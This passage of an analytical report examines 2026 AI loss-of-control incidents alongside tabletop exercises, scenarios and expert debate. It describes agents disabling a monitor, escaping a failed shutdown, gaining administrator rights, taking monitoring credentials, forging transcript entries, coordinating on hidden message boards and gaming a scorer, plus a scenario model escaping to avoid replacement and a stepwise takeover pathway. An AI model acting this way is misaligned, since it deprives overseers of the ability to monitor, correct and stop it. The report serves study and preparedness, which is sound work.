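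Treating the agent as the controller suggests clearer instructions, while treating the safety team as the controller suggests a monitor that agents have no permission to change. The monitor is probably the better repair, because it would work whatever the agents' reasons were.

No published account describes the September and October failures happening in the same run. If they had, and the September agent had first disabled the monitor that caught it, no alert would have appeared after 15 minutes and staff would have had no reason to intervene. If the automatic shutdown relies on the same monitor, even a working switch would not have been triggered. The run would have continued until the agent finished, its budget ran out or another check caught it. Without another check, the failure could have gone undiscovered for weeks or months until someone reviewed old runs, as happened in the Medicare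 case.

Investigators might then have missed the broken switch in their review. They would have found and repaired a disabled monitor, but nobody would have tried the switch, so it would still have been broken when the next agent escaped.

The combination would have removed people's chance to respond, but it would not have made the September agent more destructive. The damage would still have depended on the agent's task and what it could reach. The agent was trying to find a blogger's name and sent 19 messages to a chatbot, and a longer run might have produced only more messages. If the monitoring had been weaker but still working, the alert might only have come later. A separate record of network traffic, out of the agent's reach, might also have exposed the run.

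### Why hazard analysis gives no probability

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to estimate how likely their hazards are, because there is no agreed way to divide the routes to a loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what agents tend to do are still immature. They also chose not to rank the hazards, because a ranking based on public documents would look more precise than it is.

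The scenarios' probabilities also shouldn't be added up, because that requires scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. The September run fits at least two kinds of scenario at once. The number of scenarios also depends on how finely the analysts divide them, as the reduction from 250 to 35 shows.

For a similar reason, STPA deserves only modest credit for anticipating what happened in September. The list that Carlucci and colleagues published in June includes a broken path between controller and agent, slow decisions and late feedback, but its 35 types are so broad that they would cover most of the shutdown failures one could imagine.

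The method is more useful for finding what to test. Two of Carlucci and colleagues' requirements are that a company slow its agents down whenever they act faster than people can respond, and that it have other ways to stop an agent if shutdown fails, such as isolating its network or revoking its credentials. A company could raise test alerts in a hundred harmless runs and record how many ended and how quickly. It could then estimate the chance that shutdown fails after an alert, one of the conditional probabilities a precursor estimate needs. The result would not apply to an agent that had already disabled the alert.

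### From one company to the world

A few theories extend this kind of analysis from a single organisation to society. Global risk researchers Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues use the word polycrisis for crises in several global systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. They describe three ways this happens. Several systems can suffer the same stress, which resembles a common cause. One crisis can set off another, which resembles one incident enabling the next. Crises can also worsen each other in a loop.

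A loop of that kind could involve AI. For example, banks under attack from AI agents might hand more of their defence to their own agents. If the defending agents shared a flaw, the next attack would spread further, and the banks might respond by automating even more. Separate incidents could grow this way, but none of the 2026 incidents shows such a loop between large systems.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one. Barrett and colleagues summarise the accumulative version as one in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some trigger causes a loss of control. Contained incidents can add to this build-up if they leave something unrepaired, such as stolen passwords, forgotten copies of keys, or habits that a model learned from a badly designed task. The key left in OpenAI's package store is real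 but very small-scale evidence for the idea.

Sienicki and Sienicki outline a sequence of steps leading to a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and each step needs its own argument. In this sequence, a dangerous process involving AI has serious effects in the world, those effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild it fail too. An argument for human extinction must also explain why nobody survives, even though people live in many places and conditions.

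By this measure, the 2026 incidents are evidence mainly for the start of the sequence. The Hugging Face attack had real effects and reached several companies, but it did not spread through society, and people eventually stopped it. None of the incidents was nearly severe enough to show whether civilisation could recover.

This standard arguably brings back the chain that Leveson's method was designed to replace. Sienicki and Sienicki partly avoid this by allowing steps to overlap and by requiring analysts to examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses. They also describe a slower route without an initial disaster, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose any realistic way to take them back. Even on this route, heavy delegation does not show that the change is permanent.

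### Is a loss-of-control threat very likely eventually?

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research make the stronger claim that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain for themselves, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control if misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. The researchers think society will probably reach this state unless it handles the pressures well, because companies and governments have strong reasons to give capable systems more access. After that, nobody could guarantee that a malfunction would never happen.

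The conclusion that such a threat will eventually arise holds only if the yearly chance does not fall quickly towards zero. If the chance were 1% every year, the chance of at least one such threat in a century would be 63%, and it would approach certainty over longer periods. At 0.1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 10%. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved each year, the total would stay below 2% however long one waited. Stix and colleagues give a reason to expect that the yearly chance will not fall so quickly, namely continued progress and pressure to use AI in more important places, but they do not estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios.

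The events of 2026 support the claim about triggers. Agents misbehaved at several companies, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown malfunctioned when it was needed. The evidence that society is already in a state of vulnerability is much weaker. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights in two companies' systems, but people could still revoke their access and end their runs.

The word "threat" can also cover very different outcomes. If it includes any event in which an agent escapes its limits and people have to stop it, the prediction has already come true. If it means an event that could defeat every available response, the incidents so far do not show that one is coming. Stix and colleagues think society could hold the state of vulnerability in suspension with emergency plans, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do, so their claim is compatible with people stopping every threat.

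People could also leave the state by taking back permissions, which would be easiest while they can still do without the agents. One of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios describes a later stage, in which the controllers know they should take a system offline but leave it running because too much depends on it.

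## Exercises, written scenarios and expert judgement

Nobody has yet had to stop a combined failure that hit several essential services at once. The nearest substitute for real experience is to describe such an event to a group of officials and watch how they respond. In such exercises in 2025 and 2026, players repeatedly found that they had no plan, no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, or no way to switch off the affected systems.

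### Several problems on one table

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise the institute ran on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and hints that China had discovered artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can).

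The design resembles a case of coinciding incidents, because players had to deal with several problems before they knew whether the problems were connected. They struggled to work out how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, and what the law allowed. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every contingency.

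The institute ran a second exercise in June 2025, also about a loss of control at a laboratory, and has reported its results only together with April's. It has drawn two different conclusions from them. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that the exercises had revealed a gap between what laboratories and policymakers know about loss of control. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the exercises had shown that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI systems can do. An exercise can support the first conclusion, but the second depends on how well real monitors work, which role-players can't show. The twelve weeks that Services Australia spent unaware of its breach are much better evidence for the second.

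The April players also studied the institute's research on AI risks before the scenario began, which may have shaped what they noticed. The institute's account omits the number of players and what each team decided, so an outsider can't tell whether any team would have contained the first problem before the other problems arose.

### Four crisis meetings at RAND

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 players in total. The players acted as senior national security officials advising the president. When the first turn opens, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried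 out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan, whereas if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They would have struggled to do both, but they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

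The same problem arose on a small scale in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could take the first step without identifying the attacker, but OpenAI, which could have ended the runs, did not know that the agents were its own. Several unrelated incidents at once would make it harder to identify who was responsible, because the evidence would point to several culprits while officials might be looking for one. Robot Insurgency did not test this situation, since all its attacks had a single source.

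In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was feasible. Many also thought that a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop. That opinion is weak evidence, because the scenario's designers had already placed the agents everywhere by the start of the second turn. The doubts about shutdown are more informative, because the rules told players to assume that today's vulnerabilities still existed.

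Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts, and in one run they filled 11 of the 12 seats. RAND looked for officials whose work touched on AI or national security and invited more on the advice of its own AI specialists. People chosen this way know the subject but are also more likely than most to find the scenario believable. Players from other fields might have added practical knowledge, as a city waterworks engineer might have known whether the pumps could run by hand.

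*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anyone can download it. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that would do nothing about a rival model already on thousands of private machines.

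These exercises concern misuse, but they are more relevant to contained incidents than Robot Insurgency is. The officials had trouble deciding when a stream of routine attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating this when they could have been responding. A failure made up of many small incidents would present the same difficulty, because no single incident would seem to justify declaring an emergency.

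In another of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while other groups deliberately use AI to cause harm. The researchers ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants.

Girven counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in RAND's programme. Every run starts with a crisis, and the second turn usually makes it worse, so no number of these runs could show how often an incident would end on its own. RAND could also run a scenario in which the alarm is false or the agents stop on the first evening, to see whether players who expect a catastrophe shut down a power grid unnecessarily.

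### Plans for an event that has already begun

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warned that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone notices. Among other things, it recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and that developers regularly rehearse their own procedures.

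The Medicare breach showed the reporting problem a year later, when OpenAI's warning sat in a mailbox for public tip-offs. Reporting would matter even more if several incidents happened at once. In the earlier example of the bank, the port and the water company, staff at a shared reporting desk could have told the overloaded specialists which of the three could safely wait.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control, which helps in deciding how to respond. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. In an accidental one, people lose control because they depend too heavily on AI, or because many systems interact too fast for anyone to follow. One accidental type is what he calls a cascade event, in which a failure spreads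 through loosely connected AI systems without any of them intending it, much as a flash crash spreads through a stock market. This is close to what the combination argument describes.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, like the rules that halt share trading during a steep fall. They work if breaking the connection ends the trouble. An adversary will adapt, so he recommends responding to one with a series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

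The Hugging Face attack has features of both types, which Gruetzemacher allows can overlap. It began as an accident, with broken tasks and a shared login, and there is no sign that the agents wanted to escape human control for its own sake. But breaking the connection did not end the problem. OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board in early July, and agents had built another within about a day of the tests resuming. A responder who saw only an accident in July would have reset the system too early, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

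He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken breaker leaves the system disconnected. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, the agent kept running.

The framework is less helpful when incidents coincide. It sorts incidents into three severity classes. The lowest requires measures only at a single facility, and the highest justifies shutting down critical infrastructure across whole regions. Because the framework classifies each incident separately, three small incidents on the same weekend would all fall in the lowest class, even if together they occupied every specialist in the country.

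Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, takes up the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world and can survive without human maintenance. He examines three things the United States might try quickly and alone:

- **Nuclear explosions in space**, whose electromagnetic pulse might damage the electronics an AI runs on. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for a first strike.
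- **An internet shutdown.** The network has too many owners and routes for one country to close it reliably, and people would lose it as a means of coordinating their own response.
- **Specialised AI tools** that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Nobody has built one for this purpose, and it might get out of control too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. This supports the premise that people could not stop the joint event, but only if that event had already gone far beyond anything seen in 2026. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and ending the run was enough to stop the escaped agents of 2026.

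That may not remain true. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Even an ordinary assistant can be hard to stop. When the open-source agent OpenClaw was about to delete a batch of AI safety specialist Summer Yue's emails, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

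### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Written scenarios can go further than an exercise, because their authors can follow a chain of events for years. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, tells a story in which many separate problems with AI feed one another. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by the AI Futures Project. These are its main links:

1. In early 2026, a developer builds the first model that can copy itself across rented computers without human control.
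2. About six months later, someone openly releases a model capable enough to do this. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out with money and a mission.
3. The copies multiply to about 100,000 by November 2026. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres.
4. In February 2027, China steals a stronger American model, Agent-2. Both countries use it for cyberwar, copies leak onto the black market, and the uncontrolled population reaches about a million.
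5. Terrorists use Agent-2 to work on a biological weapon. An engineered pandemic begins in August, perhaps because of them and perhaps because of careless research elsewhere.
6. In October, a far more capable model, Agent-4, learns that its developer plans to replace it, and escapes.
7. The United States and China jointly build a superintelligent AI to counter it. Agent-4's successor negotiates a settlement and receives territory in space.

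Ånestrand supports the story with separate forecasts of when models will be able to copy themselves, what might start the first wave, how many copies there will be and whether Agent-4's developer could keep control of it. He also analyses regulation and how well policymakers have prepared. Because he attached dates and numbers, readers can now check the part of the story set in 2026.

| Prediction for 2026 | Outcome by early December |
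|---|---|
| A model can copy itself without human control | Partly true. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81% of laboratory attempts, under instructions |
| People can openly download a model that can do this | Partly true. Alibaba's Qwen completed the cycle in the laboratory, but keeping copies running in the real world is harder |
| About 100,000 uncontrolled copies exist by November | Failed. No public evidence of such a population |
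| Governments form teams to hunt the copies, and the public briefly panics | Failed. Officials have reacted to contained incidents instead |
| States send out agents for cyberwar that partly fund themselves | Mostly failed. Spies have used AI agents, but people chose the targets and supplied the resources |
| Most uncontrolled agents earn money to buy more computing power | Failed as stated. Criminals used agents for extortion, but no agent is known to support itself |
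| Some agents take part in AI-only online communities | True in an unexpected form. Agents in tests used a disused wiki and other sites as message boards |

According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. This is weak evidence that AI agents may seek their own resources, and it is still far from an agent paying its own running costs.

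Ånestrand was roughly right about AI abilities but wrong about what people and agents would do with them. He expected 100,000 copies to cause a public panic. Hidden copies could exist, but a panic like that would be hard to miss. He also expected the trouble in 2026 to come from outsiders who released agents, with the leading companies helping to clean up, but the most serious known attack came from inside one of those companies during a test.

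The failure of the first wave removes only some of the later links. Without a population of rogue copies, someone could still steal Agent-2, and Agent-4 could still escape. The story also gives a reason for hope, because its constant crises create the political will for the two governments to cooperate. Carlsmith thought this kind of learning from smaller failures might prevent a catastrophe.

The timeline's detail makes it checkable but also persuasive. The black market, the pandemic and the escape are easy to picture, which invites the conjunction fallacy, where people judge a series of events more likely than one of those events alone. Agreement among several scenarios does not help, because scenarios that borrow from each other can repeat the same guess. To prepare his own scenario, Ånestrand compared other people's stories of an escaped AI in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, and he told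 readers that the comparison did not try to establish what was most plausible.

### What Cotra meant by "more than 50%"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get. She also wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

She started from the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. She thought the July agents had covered more than half the distance from there to a takeover in their numbers, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. She did not mean that a takeover was 50% likely. A takeover in this sense would begin with the AI company. She added a longer explanation at the end of August, after readers asked what she had meant.

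In Cotra's explanation, agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They then draw newer models into it and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As staff hand over more work, the agents come to control the company and the development of its next models. If governments and armed forces depend on those models by then, the agents could seize power over those institutions too. Cotra expects that agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She gives no date for the later steps, which she calls plausible but not certain.

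The events of July support the first step better than the later ones. Agents held administrator rights inside OpenAI, obtained credentials for its monitoring sensors and learned to put false entries in their own transcripts. The later steps require agents to hide from people for months, whereas the July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Cotra concedes this but thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. That is a guess about how agents with a different goal would have behaved. The alarm on 19 July went off more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, which suggests that hiding would not have been easy.

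There is no agreed way to measure half of a takeover, so the figure mainly shows how alarmed she was. Her alarm still deserves some weight because she began the investigation with wrong ideas about how many agents took part and why they attacked, and the evidence changed her mind. But she studied the worst case OpenAI knew of, and someone who had spent the same week reading uneventful transcripts might have been less alarmed.

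### Russell and the United Nations panel

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a stronger claim than Cotra about the present. According to Hindustan Times, he told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. He said this had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

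OpenAI's published account supports a milder version. Agents took control of a cluster in the company's research systems, and responders began stopping them only five and a half hours after the first alert. That was a loss of control under a literal reading of the European Code of Practice, but not under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Russell's extension to finance is an analogy, though a reasonable one. A market can fall a long way in minutes, so five and a half hours would be far too long. Hindustan Times also mentions reports that several American banks are limiting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop them.

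The first report of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented in September 2026, treats loss of control as a practical threshold at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The threshold has no minimum duration or level of harm, so some contained incidents would cross it. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said safeguards must cover both the AI and the system around it, and must keep working as agents become more capable. The Hugging Face attack supports covering both, because it depended on persistent models and a flawed package store.

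A rise in reported incidents adds to the sense of urgency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. However, the Hugging Face attack became public during those 30 days, and some of the rise may have come from people becoming more alert to such incidents and reporting more of them.

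### Engineering faults and misread instructions

Other experts think this language gives the machines too much credit. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, wrote in an article for the university that the attack resulted from "serious technical blunders". Training rewards an agent for actions that raise its score, so if the scoring system fails to detect bad actions, the agent learns them without any ill intent. The sandbox also had holes. Dooms objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the message boards as three "AI civilisations" because it presents a company's mistakes as an achievement.

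Dooms's account fits much of the evidence. OpenAI rewarded an agent for exploiting a flaw in a training task, and the agents in July attacked a real company over a scoring rule that nobody was applying. Her account is less convincing as reassurance. She suggests a better reward function as the remedy, but the old one failed because it is hard to notice every bad action. Dooms herself blames careless practices in the race between AI companies and expects that the worst accident is still to come.

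Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* quotes two engineers who emphasise that AI systems can misunderstand their instructions or limits. Aanjhan Ranganathan says that AI "hasn't gone rogue". A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. He also blames people who set up sandboxes badly. Lili Su adds that a model may fail to recognise an important limit if its training left out unusual cases.

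Ranganathan's explanation fits OpenAI's long-horizon model well, since the model followed a contest's posting instructions over those of OpenAI's staff. It fits two other cases less well, because the agents involved had not confused an email with an order. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, and in AISI's test, an agent invented people to press a maintainer. Ranganathan also thinks AI is revealing human errors faster than people are ready for, which puts him closer to Russell's worry than his opening line suggests.

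An article in The National Interest (2026) puts the responsibility on people more bluntly. People lowered the safety limits for OpenAI's test, designed the sandbox, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Each of these decisions could have been reviewed and prevented.

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants most of the sceptics' facts about the test. But he replies that people who worry about misalignment have always predicted an AI that does harm while following its task, and that this doesn't require malice. He also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has left its developer's servers and acts to evade human control. (Hammond is not the lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.) By that standard, the known agents of 2026 misbehaved but were not rogue, and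 Ånestrand's first wave has not begun.

Much of the disagreement concerns different premises of the combination argument.

| Expert | Premise most at issue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | People could not stop the joint event | Could come true if agents gain a hidden foothold in an AI company |
| Russell | People could not stop the joint event | Already true for a time inside one company |
| Lu | The barriers could fail together | Safeguards have to cover the whole system |
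| Dooms | Each ingredient has occurred | The accidents are real, but "rogue" agents are a misleading description |
| Ranganathan and Su | Each ingredient has occurred | The agents misread limits that people had set badly |
| The National Interest | The barriers could fail together | People could have prevented each failure |

The doubts about the first premise mostly concern motives, which matter little to the combination argument. The sceptics' explanations can even make a joint failure look more likely, because haste can cause failures at several companies at once. If competition leads those companies to skip the same checks, their safeguards will tend to have the same gaps.

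The National Interest's objection is more damaging, because a chain of events stops if people correct any necessary step. The objection would be even stronger if the decisions had been unrelated. But in July, a single decision to run tests without monitors applied to tens of thousands of agents at once, and the staff who might have corrected it did not know what the agents were doing.

### Who benefits from each reading

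Almost everyone in this debate has a professional stake in it. The National Interest suggests that AI companies prefer to talk about the technology's momentum because that draws attention away from their choices. Dooms makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, though her article concludes that the field needs mathematicians. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, on a project that covers catastrophic loss of control. A philanthropic foundation funded the research that the April exercise was meant to inform.

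RAND paid for Robot Insurgency and for Vermeer's paper partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked when he wrote his estimate. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

A claim can be true even if the speaker has an interest in making it, and some statements go against the speaker's interest. Hindustan Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and says his employer has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. His statements could serve as advertising for a powerful product, but they also give regulators a reason to intervene.

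The small size of the field may distort the picture more than money does. Vermeer helped write the report on Robot Insurgency. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and built his own framework partly on Vermeer's work. The three publications' shared warning that people are badly prepared is therefore closer to one informed opinion than three. The European exercises are a little more independent, because the players were officials from three other governments, but RAND supplied the method there too.

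Dated forecasts offer some protection because outsiders can score them without judging anyone's motives. Ånestrand's forecast has already proved partly wrong. Cotra's can be scored around the end of February 2027, unless a hidden operation has succeeded.
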